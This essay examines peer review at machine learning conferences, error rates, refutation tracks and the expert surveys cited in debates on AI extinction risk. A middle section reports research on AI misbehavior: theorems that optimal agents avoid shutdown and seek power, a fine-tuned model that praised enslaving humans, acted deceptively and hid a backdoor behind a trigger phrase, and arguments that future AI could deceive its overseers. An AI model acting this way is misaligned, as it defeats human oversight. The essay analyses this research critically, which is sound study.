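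It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Slightly over half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics.

| Venue | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 5.28 | 36.0% |

The researchers checked all 316 mistakes the model flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure how many it missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the model found 60%. If both figures held for the whole sample, the true average would be 4.66 × 0.832/0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted errors may not resemble natural ones and the 60 papers all came from the group with a potentially substantive flag. The 83.2% figure also comes from the researchers' own checks.

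The third column of the table covers substantive mistakes, which Bianchi and colleagues define as those that could change some of the results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One of their examples is an ICLR 2018 paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of items, when it was about 0.3 million. This misleads readers about the data, but the method may still work as reported. In a more serious example, an ICLR 2021 paper on graph networks included a theorem that different graphs always get different representations. The proof wrongly assumed that if two graphs have the same pooled representation, their individual nodes must match one to one. Because the definition covers both kinds of mistake, the share of NeurIPS papers with a false main result is presumably much smaller than the 30.8% in the table. The study doesn't estimate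 that share.

The human checkers mostly agreed with the model about which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model labeled 76 as substantive and the humans labeled 86, including 62 of the model's 76.

Flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, because the count also rose when the model read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The cause could be overworked reviewers, but it could equally be that authors are making more mistakes while reviewers catch the same proportion, or that recent papers fit more formulas into the same space. Papers in TMLR, a journal without a conference deadline, had the most flagged mistakes, so the conference calendar is probably not the only cause.

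Bianchi and colleagues looked only at published papers, so they can't say whether review reduces errors. Running the same checker on ICLR's accepted and rejected papers from one year would show whether the committee's decisions are related to mistakes of this kind.

Even a perfect version of this checker would miss most of the problems found in the reruns, because badly tuned baselines, variants that did well by chance and unrealistic assumptions don't cause arithmetic errors. The error counts and the reruns therefore cover largely different faults, and neither kind of check replaces the other. Invented references, which some conferences now search for, are a third kind of fault.

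### What benchmarks get right

Each rerun was possible only because the original paper had made a definite claim about a public test, so these findings don't show that benchmarks are a bad way to do science. Agarwal and colleagues could re-evaluate six years of reinforcement learning because the papers used shared tasks. If each group had described its results in its own words and used private data, there would have been nothing to rerun.

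Koch and colleagues criticize how the field uses benchmarks, but they list other advantages. Collecting and labeling data is expensive, and when a rich institution pays for it once, small groups can use the result. Researchers can use an agreed number to settle arguments that might otherwise drag on, and to rely less on slow institutions such as peer review. Some concentration on one benchmark is also healthy, because when many people use a test, somebody will find its faults.

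When researchers collect new questions for an old benchmark, models often score lower than before but keep roughly the same order. If most published gains were luck, the order would change much more. This suggests that large differences between models are usually real, but it is weaker evidence that small ones are. In the example of the twenty variants, the false gain of 0.93 points would disappear on a new test, while the ranking of models that differ by five or ten points each would hardly change.

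Some of the best criticism of accepted papers comes from the same community and the same conferences. Somebody caught each of the errors described here, and in several cases the critics were prominent. Science is supposed to work this way. But the criticism came after acceptance, sometimes years after, and outsiders who knew only that a paper was "published at ICML" had no sign that it was coming.

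### Where corrections end up

A reader who finds a paper in the proceedings may never learn that someone has refuted it. Journals can correct or retract a paper, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the big machine learning conferences generally have no process for either. They have no standing editorial board to remove clearly flawed papers, and they rely on authors to withdraw their own, which authors almost never do.

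Critics therefore publish wherever they can. Jordan posted the finding about the optimizer only on Twitter, because Jordan didn't think the field would value a paper about it. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments around the internet. The online journal Distill published a critique of a well-known paper on images that fool neural networks, but the critique has 2% as many citations as the paper.

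ICLR's public comments ought to be a better outlet for objections. In 2024, Schaeffer used them to argue that a submission had left out evidence against its own thesis. The area chair recommended rejection, but one or more senior chairs overruled that, and the paper became a Spotlight. Schaeffer may have been wrong, but no independent expert ever ruled on the objection in public.

Schaeffer and colleagues think it is impractical to fix the problem by improving review before publication. Reviewers have a few weeks and little incentive to be thorough, and finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes longer. So they propose that conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Submissions would have to be rigorous and constructive, and address an important claim in an influential paper. The criticized authors would take part in the review.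 The conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, so that readers of either would see the other.

There are three objections that they take seriously.

- Good refutations already get into the main conference, and the re-evaluation of reinforcement learning even won an award. They answer that such papers have a harder time than most, since reviewers often don't care about the work under attack and occasionally are its authors' colleagues.
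- A special track might attract petty or hostile submissions. Strict criteria and a right of reply should help, although nobody can know how much before trying it.
- Refutations can be wrong. Critics of one method for making image classifiers robust first claimed that it failed, then found mistakes in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

The last objection seems the strongest, because committees often disagree about ordinary papers. Review would be no more reliable a check on a refutation than on the paper it refutes. Still, readers would be better off with two reviewed papers that contradict each other than with one reviewed paper and a social media thread.

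NeurIPS accepted Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal into its 2025 track for position papers. *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (Li, 2025) calls for a similar platform in statistics, possibly on arXiv, and describes what Li considers critical errors in the proofs of two published journal papers.

No major machine learning conference appears to have created the track. The nearest thing is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018 to get researchers to repeat published experiments. Until recently it was a separate event. For the 2025 edition, papers first had to be accepted by TMLR, according to MLRC's *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025*. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its May newsletter that the challenge would be an official track of that year's conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* calls this the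 first dedicated home for reproducibility research inside a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the plan as an experiment, and authors can present only at the Sydney site.

It is unclear whether the 2025 proposal influenced the new track, which covers only part of what the proposal asked for. The challenge goes beyond rerunning code, since its 2025 call also invited work on whether published claims generalize. But Schaeffer and colleagues chose the word "refutations" because they also wanted papers that accept the experiment and dispute the conclusion, as the critique of the predictions about degrading models does. That critique might fit under generalization, or in the main track as a "Negative Results" paper if its authors can persuade reviewers who may have no interest in the original.

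### Claims without a benchmark

When a paper claims a higher benchmark score, reviewers have a standard way to check it. They ask for a comparison with a missing baseline or a test on another dataset, the authors run it, and a skeptic can repeat the experiment later. This routine has the weaknesses described above, but a reviewer can apply it without especially deep knowledge of the subject.

Reviewers have no such routine test for a claim without a benchmark. Suppose a paper argues that future systems will learn to hide their intentions from their developers, or that they will always remain tools. No dataset contains those systems, so reviewers cannot check for a better score or ask for a comparison with a rival method. They can still look for gaps in the argument, as reviewers of theory do with proofs, but that takes a different skill, and asking for one more experiment is little help.

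Some claims can't be tested because of how they are worded. Carlini complained in 2020 that the creators of InstaHide, a method for training on private images, had called it private "without ever saying what that means". Without a definition of privacy, no attack could strictly refute them. Claims that an AI system is "safe" or "under control" are open to the same complaint until the people making them say what would count as a failure.

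A benchmark for such a claim helps only if it measures the right thing. Bean and colleagues single out alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend, as an area where definitions are often contested. It was the subject of 8.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. A paper could report raising a model's harmlessness score above every rival's, and the result could hold up in a fair rerun, but readers could still disagree about whether the model had become any less dangerous.

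## Papers on catastrophic risk in front of reviewers

All three conferences have accepted papers that people cite in arguments about AI catastrophe, even though reviewers have no routine test for claims about future systems. Such a paper usually contains a result that reviewers can examine, such as a proof or an experiment, and readers then draw a wider conclusion from it. In four well-known papers, the wider conclusion goes far beyond the result. Only the reviews could show whether reviewers objected to that conclusion, since acceptance alone doesn't.

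### A theorem about seeking power

An old worry about AI is that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in their NeurIPS paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A state's power is roughly how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

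A small example shows why power is useful for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or walk into a corridor that leads to *n* other final states. In the long run, only the reward of the final state matters. If the *n* + 1 final states have different rewards, there are (*n* + 1)! ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the highest reward in *n*! of these. Shutdown is therefore optimal in 1/(*n* + 1) of cases. With nine other final states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 90% of the reward functions.

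Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power for most reward functions. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. But "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers don't pick theirs at random. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. To conclude that real AI systems will seek power, a reader must also assume that training produces a nearly optimal policy for a reward function that resembles the typical one.

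Turner no longer accepts that step. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post presenting the work, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main complaint is that the post portrays reward unrealistically. Developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal. Turner recommends later work that moved away from optimal policies.

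Philosophers have also criticized the theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using the leading theorems as evidence that artificial agents are likely to seek power.

A NeurIPS reviewer could have checked every line of the proof, found it correct and rightly recommended acceptance, and the paper could still be weak evidence about trained systems. A reader who knows the paper only from the proceedings is unlikely to see Turner's note.

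### An experiment on insecure code

In the ICML paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how further training changed the behavior of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They trained it on examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

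In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the broad misbehavior did not appear. Insecure code alone therefore isn't the cause, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. It then misbehaved only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

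Reviewers know how to handle claims like these, and other teams can repeat the work. Soligo and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended it in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They built datasets that produce the effect more consistently and found that differently trained models end up with the same internal representation of general misalignment. They could also train a model to misbehave only on the narrow task, but they had to add a penalty to the training. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable when they disturbed the model.

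The experiment is alarming because it suggests how easily a developer could spoil a model by accident. It doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect, since the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, or that a model which praises enslavement in a chat would act on that if it had the means. Betley and colleagues call a full explanation "an open challenge for future work", and the follow-up study has provided part of one.

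### An argument about systems that don't exist yet

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) extrapolates to future systems. ICLR published it as a regular conference paper, although Ngo and colleagues call it a position paper in the abstract. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that may surpass people at many critical tasks. They argue that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, develop goals that carry over to situations outside its training, and pursue those goals by seeking power. They also review early evidence for each of these behaviors.

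Because the sentence uses the word "could", a reviewer can accept it whether they consider the scenario 2% or 90% likely. Anyone who cites the paper to show that AGI will probably behave this way is adding a probability that isn't in its abstract.

Ngo and colleagues also argue that such systems "may appear aligned even when they are not". This is a reasonable concern, and the trigger phrase in the insecure-code experiment is a small example of it. But it limits what a skeptical reviewer can ask for, because good behavior in a test would be weak evidence against the thesis. A reviewer can still ask how a system would come to hide its goals, and whether the cited evidence involves the same mechanism.

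The preprint's abstract is more strongly worded than the one in the ICLR proceedings. It includes a sentence, missing from the ICLR abstract, saying that the deployment of misaligned AGI might irreversibly undermine human control over the world. Ngo and colleagues have posted eight versions of the preprint since 2022, the latest in May 2025, and could have changed it for many reasons, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers had the sentence removed. Someone who cites "an ICLR paper" for a claim about permanent loss of control should check that the published version contains it.

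### A reassuring result about sudden abilities

Readers also overstate results that suggest greater risk. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models have "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and which nobody could have predicted from smaller models' performance. If useful abilities appear without warning, dangerous ones might too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation for emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, presented at NeurIPS 2023. They argued that, for the same model outputs, an ability can seem to appear suddenly or gradually depending on how researchers score it. Schaeffer later co-wrote the proposal for a refutations track.

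Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the scoring rule gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
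| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but in the right column it seems useless for a long time and then suddenly competent.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* makes a claim about particular tasks, model families and ways of scoring, but people often shorten it. In 2026 slides of the same title, the ReFORM Reading Group asks whether emergent abilities are real and gives the paper's answer as "no". The group then explains the argument, so the shorthand is harmless for an audience of researchers. In a policy debate, people could easily take the same "no" as an assurance that there will be warning before dangerous abilities appear.

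The result doesn't support that assurance, because some tasks are all or nothing. If a cyberattack has ten steps and fails unless every step works, the right-hand column describes the danger, however smooth the left-hand one is. To get a warning, someone would have to find the smooth measure beforehand and know what level of it is dangerous. In a personal blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the original claim partly by arguing that extrapolating from smaller models does not easily predict these abilities. This objection and the arithmetic can both be right, since they concern different questions.

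### What reviewers of position papers judge

Authors who want to defend a conclusion directly can now do so in a position paper. ICML opened a separate track for such papers in 2024. NeurIPS started its own in 2025, which Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) announced in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*.

Reviewers of position papers are not meant to judge a paper by whether they agree with its thesis. ICML's 2024 review form instructed reviewers not to comment on whether they agreed with the paper's position. NeurIPS says that reviewers should primarily judge whether a position is compelling and deserves more exposure, "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees". This changes a reviewer's job considerably, as the 2024 forms for ICML's two tracks show.

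| | Main track, ICML 2024 | Position papers, ICML 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 1 to 4 | Soundness, presentation, contribution | Support, significance, discussion, presentation, context |
| Highest overall score (10) | Technically flawless, with groundbreaking impact | Outstanding, exceptionally clear argument about a timely, urgent issue |
| Example of a weakness in a borderline accept (5) | Limited evaluation | Unclear reasoning or limited support for the claims |
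| Example of a reject (3) | Technical flaws, weak evaluation | Logical flaws, inadequate support, an issue of limited scope |

On the review form for position papers, "support" was the closest criterion to soundness, and reviewers could reject a paper for bad logic. But they scored "discussion" separately, based on how likely the topic was to inspire constructive debate, and a thesis that many people consider wrong can score well on that.

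The rules sensibly don't require reviewers to agree with a paper's thesis. If they did, the track would publish mostly what most researchers already think, and unpopular warnings and unpopular reassurances would both disappear. The drawback is that acceptance is more a sign that a paper is worth hearing than that it is true. ICML could properly accept two papers with opposite theses in the same year.

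ICML has since made its requirements stricter. Its 2026 call requires an "Alternative Views" section in the main text that answers at least one credible opposing position, and it rules out strawmen. A position must also be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". This standard is awkward for claims about catastrophe, because researchers could not publish a confirmation if AI had permanently removed people from control, and a long period without such an event does not prove that it will never happen. Authors can avoid this problem by committing to nearer predictions, such as what a certain kind of model will do in a certain kind of test.

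NeurIPS moved in the same direction after a difficult first year. For 2026, it puts more weight on how well authors argue a position, rather than just on its potential to create discussion, and says more clearly that they should support it with evidence (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must also explain why the topic matters now rather than assume its importance. Position papers must be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copyediting and similar small changes.

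### How selective the tracks are

When ICML introduced its track for position papers, it expected to accept about the same share of them as of main-track papers. Its fact sheet for the following year lists 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, but gives an acceptance rate only for the main track, 27% (ICML, 2025).

NeurIPS was much more selective. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) counted 657 submissions. After desk rejections and withdrawals, 496 were left, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of them, about 8%. The main track accepted 24.5% that year.

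The organizers accepted only 8% of papers so that they could give each accepted author more attention and publicity, so the low rate doesn't show that papers received three times as much scrutiny. They turned down some papers of high technical merit because only specialists could have discussed them. Some authors complained of a bias against technical topics, and the organizers of the 2026 track concede that their reviewers may have had too narrow a range of expertise. They now recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks.

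About 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive, so the organizers needed many emergency reviewers to get three reviews for every paper, and decisions came late. Authors could not write a rebuttal. They filled in a survey instead, and could ask for adjudication if they suspected misconduct. Area chairs read the surveys, but a position paper is mostly argument, and an objection is not fully tested if the paper's authors cannot respond to it. For 2026, NeurIPS has restored the discussion between authors and reviewers.

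### Accepted papers on both sides

The bibliographic database dblp lists 73 position papers in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). Only one has existential risk in its title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They are concerned that people could lose their influence over society gradually, without a sudden takeover. The list also includes *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, and *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work*, by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, one of twelve papers chosen for a talk. Both titles direct attention to other concerns, though neither denies that AI could be catastrophic.

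*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, listed by ICML (2026), challenges the case for alarm more directly. It responds to METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. METR argues that this "time horizon" has grown exponentially since 2019. Ge and colleagues fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to METR's data and find that its inflection point, after which growth slows, has already passed.

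The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic function, f(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))). It starts out almost exactly like an exponential, reaches half of its ceiling *K* at the inflection point *t*₀, and then levels off. The two are hard to tell apart from early data. At a time 3/*r* before the inflection, the logistic curve is only about 5% below the matching exponential, a gap that measurement error can easily hide. This supports the broader complaint of Ge and colleagues that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but it also makes their own fit fragile.

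If Ge and colleagues' fit describes the time horizon itself, the horizon is past its inflection point and already above half of its ceiling, so it can never double again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By May, METR had put a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. A logistic curve that matched the January figure and was already past its inflection would have a ceiling below 11 hours, so the newer result would refute it. That undercuts any reassurance a reader took from the paper's title, but it doesn't affect the paper's point about fragility, and Ge and colleagues say they don't aim to provide a rigorous forecast of their own.

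Other papers accepted in 2026 are harder to place on either side. Fujimoto and Benz ask AI researchers to lead work on arms control for military AI, and argue that a focus on superintelligence may not address the immediate dangers. Jha, Švarc and Bagiński distinguish three concepts of alignment and claim that measures that help with one can hinder another. A reviewer thinking of only one of these concepts could misjudge a paper about a different one.

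All these papers are in ICML's proceedings. ICML requires their titles to begin with "Position:", which helps, but people tend to leave the word out when they say a claim was "published at ICML".

### Arguments that developed elsewhere

Much of the case for catastrophic risk never went through these conferences. Turner traces the power-seeking work back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, and many people first came across the argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the preprint *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar gathered the evidence that misaligned systems might seek power and judged it concerning but inconclusive at the time. Hadshar thought it hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

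Critics have answered such work in philosophy papers, blog posts and comment sections. This has some advantages over conference review. Thorstad could devote a whole paper to what the theorems establish about real agents, with no rebuttal deadline and no need to recommend acceptance or rejection. Turner could change a verdict years later and put the new one at the top of the page. But nobody has to organize the criticism, so an argument that attracts no opponent gets no review, and an author can ignore a good objection without consequences.

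Even so, writers outside the conferences sometimes appeal to peer review for authority, as in the forum post *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Its author does not expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity, except by helping to create more advanced systems. The author reasons that an AI could kill everyone only if people could not shut it off, which would require it to take over infrastructure that people depend on strategically.

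Commenters then argued about the word "peer-reviewed". One said that peer review is meant to certify validity, even if reviewers sometimes make mistakes. Another replied that, to a first approximation, it certifies only that an author isn't an obvious crank and that someone in the field would find the argument interesting. The first offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists. The first commenter's view is closer to the conferences' instructions for an ordinary theorem, while the second's is close to a description of a position track. On either view, reviewing an argument that something could happen does not validate a probability such as 35%.

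### Two arguments taken apart

The works above supply most of the material for two arguments, one that AI will cause a catastrophe and one that it won't, but no single author defends either in full. Ge and colleagues supply the proof, the curve fit and a call for better methods of evaluating forecasts for the second argument, and a reader might add the remaining steps.

| Kind of premise | Argument for catastrophe | Argument against | Does review normally test it? |
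|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | For most reward functions in certain environments, optimal policies seek power | A model with separate growth in base and reasoning abilities has an inflection point soon | Yes, though not every reviewer checks the proof |
| Measured behavior | A model trained on insecure code misbehaves on unrelated subjects | A sigmoid fitted to METR's data is past its inflection point | Yes, from the reported methods, rarely by rerunning anything |
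| Extrapolation to future systems | AGI trained like today's models will deceive people and seek power | Progress will level off before systems become dangerous | Only for plausibility |
| Probability | The chance of catastrophe is above 35% | The chance is negligible | No |
| Policy conclusion | Governments should restrict the most capable systems | Governments need no special precautions | Not in the main track; position-track reviewers judge the supporting argument |

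Reviewers mostly check the kinds of claims in the first two rows, while most of the public disagreement is about the other three. Suppose careful reviewing leaves a reader 99% sure of a proof and 95% sure of an experiment, and the two are independent. If the reader gives the extrapolation a 10% chance of being right given both, the probability that all three premises hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. For a reader who gives the extrapolation 80%, it is about 75%. Both readers trust the reviewers equally, and perfect reviewing of the proof and the experiment would raise their figures only to 10% and 80%.

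The table also does not show the premise that the theorem or experiment is relevant to the systems in question. Turner's reservations are about this premise, as is the objection that an all-or-nothing attack can become possible suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. A main-track reviewer may consider the premise under significance, but can recommend a paper for its mathematics or experiments without accepting that premise.

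The 9% and 75% apply to only one argument, so they are not probabilities of catastrophe. If the extrapolation about power-seeking is wrong, people could still lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or misuse AI to cause mass deaths. Likewise, if the reassuring argument is wrong and progress doesn't level off, systems might still be easy to control.

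## What an outsider may infer from conference standing

ICLR's chairs want peer review to tell people outside the field which research is credible. Someone who relies on it for this could draw three conclusions from a researcher's conference papers: that the results are true, that the researcher is technically competent, or that the researcher is an authority on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. People who accept one of these easily go on to accept the next. There is modest evidence that the results are true, better evidence that the researcher is competent, and very little evidence that the researcher is an authority on catastrophe.

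### From acceptance to a true result

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a conference receives 100 papers, each with one main claim, and that 70 of the claims are true. Reviewers catch 30% of the false claims and reject those nine papers. They judge the other 91 papers on novelty, clarity and importance, and accept those with true claims and those with false claims at the same rate. Since 70 of the 91 claims are true, the main claim of an accepted paper has a 77% chance of being true, compared with 70% for a submitted paper. The real gain could be much smaller or larger, because nobody knows what share of false claims reviewers catch.

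Suppose that each paper also relies on a premise that no reviewer examined, for example that companies will train future systems much as they train today's, and that this premise is also true 70% of the time. Reviewers reject no paper because of it, so it is still true for 70% of accepted papers. Suppose a reader's conclusion needs both the main claim and the premise. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true rises from 49% before review to 54% after it. Even if reviewers judged the main claim perfectly, that probability would rise only to 70%.

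A paper's acceptance is only weak evidence for a premise that reviewers didn't examine, even if authors who are careful with their experiments tend to be careful with everything else. Suppose half the submissions come from careful authors, who get the claim and the premise each right 80% of the time, and half from careless authors, who get each right 60% of the time. Reviewers who catch 30% of false claims remove 6% of the careful authors' papers and 12% of the careless authors'. Careful authors then account for 52% of the remaining papers instead of 50%, and the unexamined premise is true in 70.3% of them all instead of 70%.

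### From a publication record to competence

A single acceptance is weak evidence about a researcher, since a second NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Several acceptances are much better evidence. Suppose each paper by a strong researcher has a 40% chance of acceptance, and each paper by a weak researcher has a 10% chance. If both submit ten papers, the strong researcher is about 135 times as likely to have exactly five accepted.

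However, a list of publications leaves out rejections. A weak researcher who submits 50 papers and has a 10% chance of acceptance on each will also have five accepted on average. ICLR reports that many authors with more than 20 submissions in 2026 had acceptance rates well below the conference's overall rate, so a long list can come from volume as well as skill. Its chairs also find it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers. An outsider usually can't tell what each person named on a paper did.

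Cortes and Lawrence suggest that the "real conclusion" of their 2014 experiment is that the field should give less weight to publications at top conferences when judging individual researchers. That is sensible advice for a hiring committee, which can read the papers instead. An official or a journalist often can't, and for them a record of several such papers, preferably as a main author, is still decent evidence that someone can design an experiment and knows how machine learning systems work.

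An outsider can infer less from a missing conference record than from a strong one. Companies at the frontier of AI have published less at these conferences in recent years, so some of the people who know the newest systems best may have few recent conference papers.

### How conference authors became the experts on extinction

The most widely quoted figures on what AI researchers think about human extinction come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers four times, inviting people who had published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones on six venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. It describes the latest survey, with 1,580, as the largest of AI researchers at the time, even though the survey a year earlier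 had more respondents.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organizers emailed 19,874 addresses. These belonged to people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In all, 2,052 people replied (about 10%), and 1,580 were left after the organizers removed those they had invited by mistake.

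Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Noise in peer review hardly affects the survey's average, provided that luck in getting a paper into ICML is unrelated to researchers' opinions about extinction. The low response rate could matter more. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or higher were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be 34%, not the survey's 51%. In the 2023 survey, the organizers found that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but can't rule out a difference between more and less worried researchers.

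Critics have also questioned the wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organizers reply that everyone who completed the survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction. There were four versions in all, and in 2023 three had a median of 5% and the other had 10%. That is a good answer for extinction, but other questions were far more sensitive to wording. In the latest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, and the organizers are not sure why it is 56 years later.

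According to Portfolio, the survey includes the caveats that even experts' opinions may be inaccurate on an unprecedented risk and that its sample does not represent all AI experts or the whole industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that AI experts have no track record at predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. It also cites a finding that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern, since the median date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024.

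It is reasonable to ask researchers what they believe. Other people infer authority from conference standing when they treat the answers as measurements of the risk. TIME's short profile, *Katja Grace*, mentions that the respondents had published peer-reviewed papers in top AI venues, then says they all agree on the need to prioritize safety research, but in the latest survey 72% wanted more safety research.

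Researchers also use the survey as a benchmark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with the authors surveyed in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, which the study attributes partly to who chose to attend. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of 1,321 researchers. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, since they probably reflect published polls of experts. If so, a reader who treats the survey and the models as separate sources counts some of the same opinions twice.

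### Several different ten percents

When a figure comes from experts, people tend to forget what it measured. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes this estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and changes the period to "this decade", which would usually mean by 2030.

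Another 10% figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of such an outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | Event | Period |
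|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | median 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No end date |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | Human extinction | Within the next decade |
| Panel of 272 experts | over 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | By 2030 |

These figures do not confirm each other. A bad year of cyberattacks might cost $100 billion without bringing extinction any closer.

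### Longino's four conditions

A person's publication count shows little about whether anyone has seriously criticized their claims about catastrophe. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that science owes its objectivity more to criticism from many points of view than to unbiased individuals. She sets four conditions that are a useful test of whether a community supports such criticism: it has recognized venues for criticism, its members change their beliefs in response (she calls this uptake), they share public standards that critics can appeal to, and they maintain a "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, where every qualified person gets a hearing and rank or money doesn't settle arguments.

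Conferences provide venues for debate before publication, including ICLR's public comments and position paper tracks. They provide much less afterwards, since no major machine learning conference has set up the refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. Critics of a catastrophe argument can write a position paper or a blog post, but nobody has to link it to the paper it criticizes.

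Whether the field acts on criticism is harder to judge. Authors add experiments when reviewers ask for them, and the re-evaluation of reinforcement learning papers won an award. But disproved papers mostly stay in the proceedings without a correction. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the AI Impacts surveys doubled in about a year, so opinions in the field can change quickly, but nobody has shown that criticism caused the change. New products, news coverage or a different set of respondents could also have caused it.

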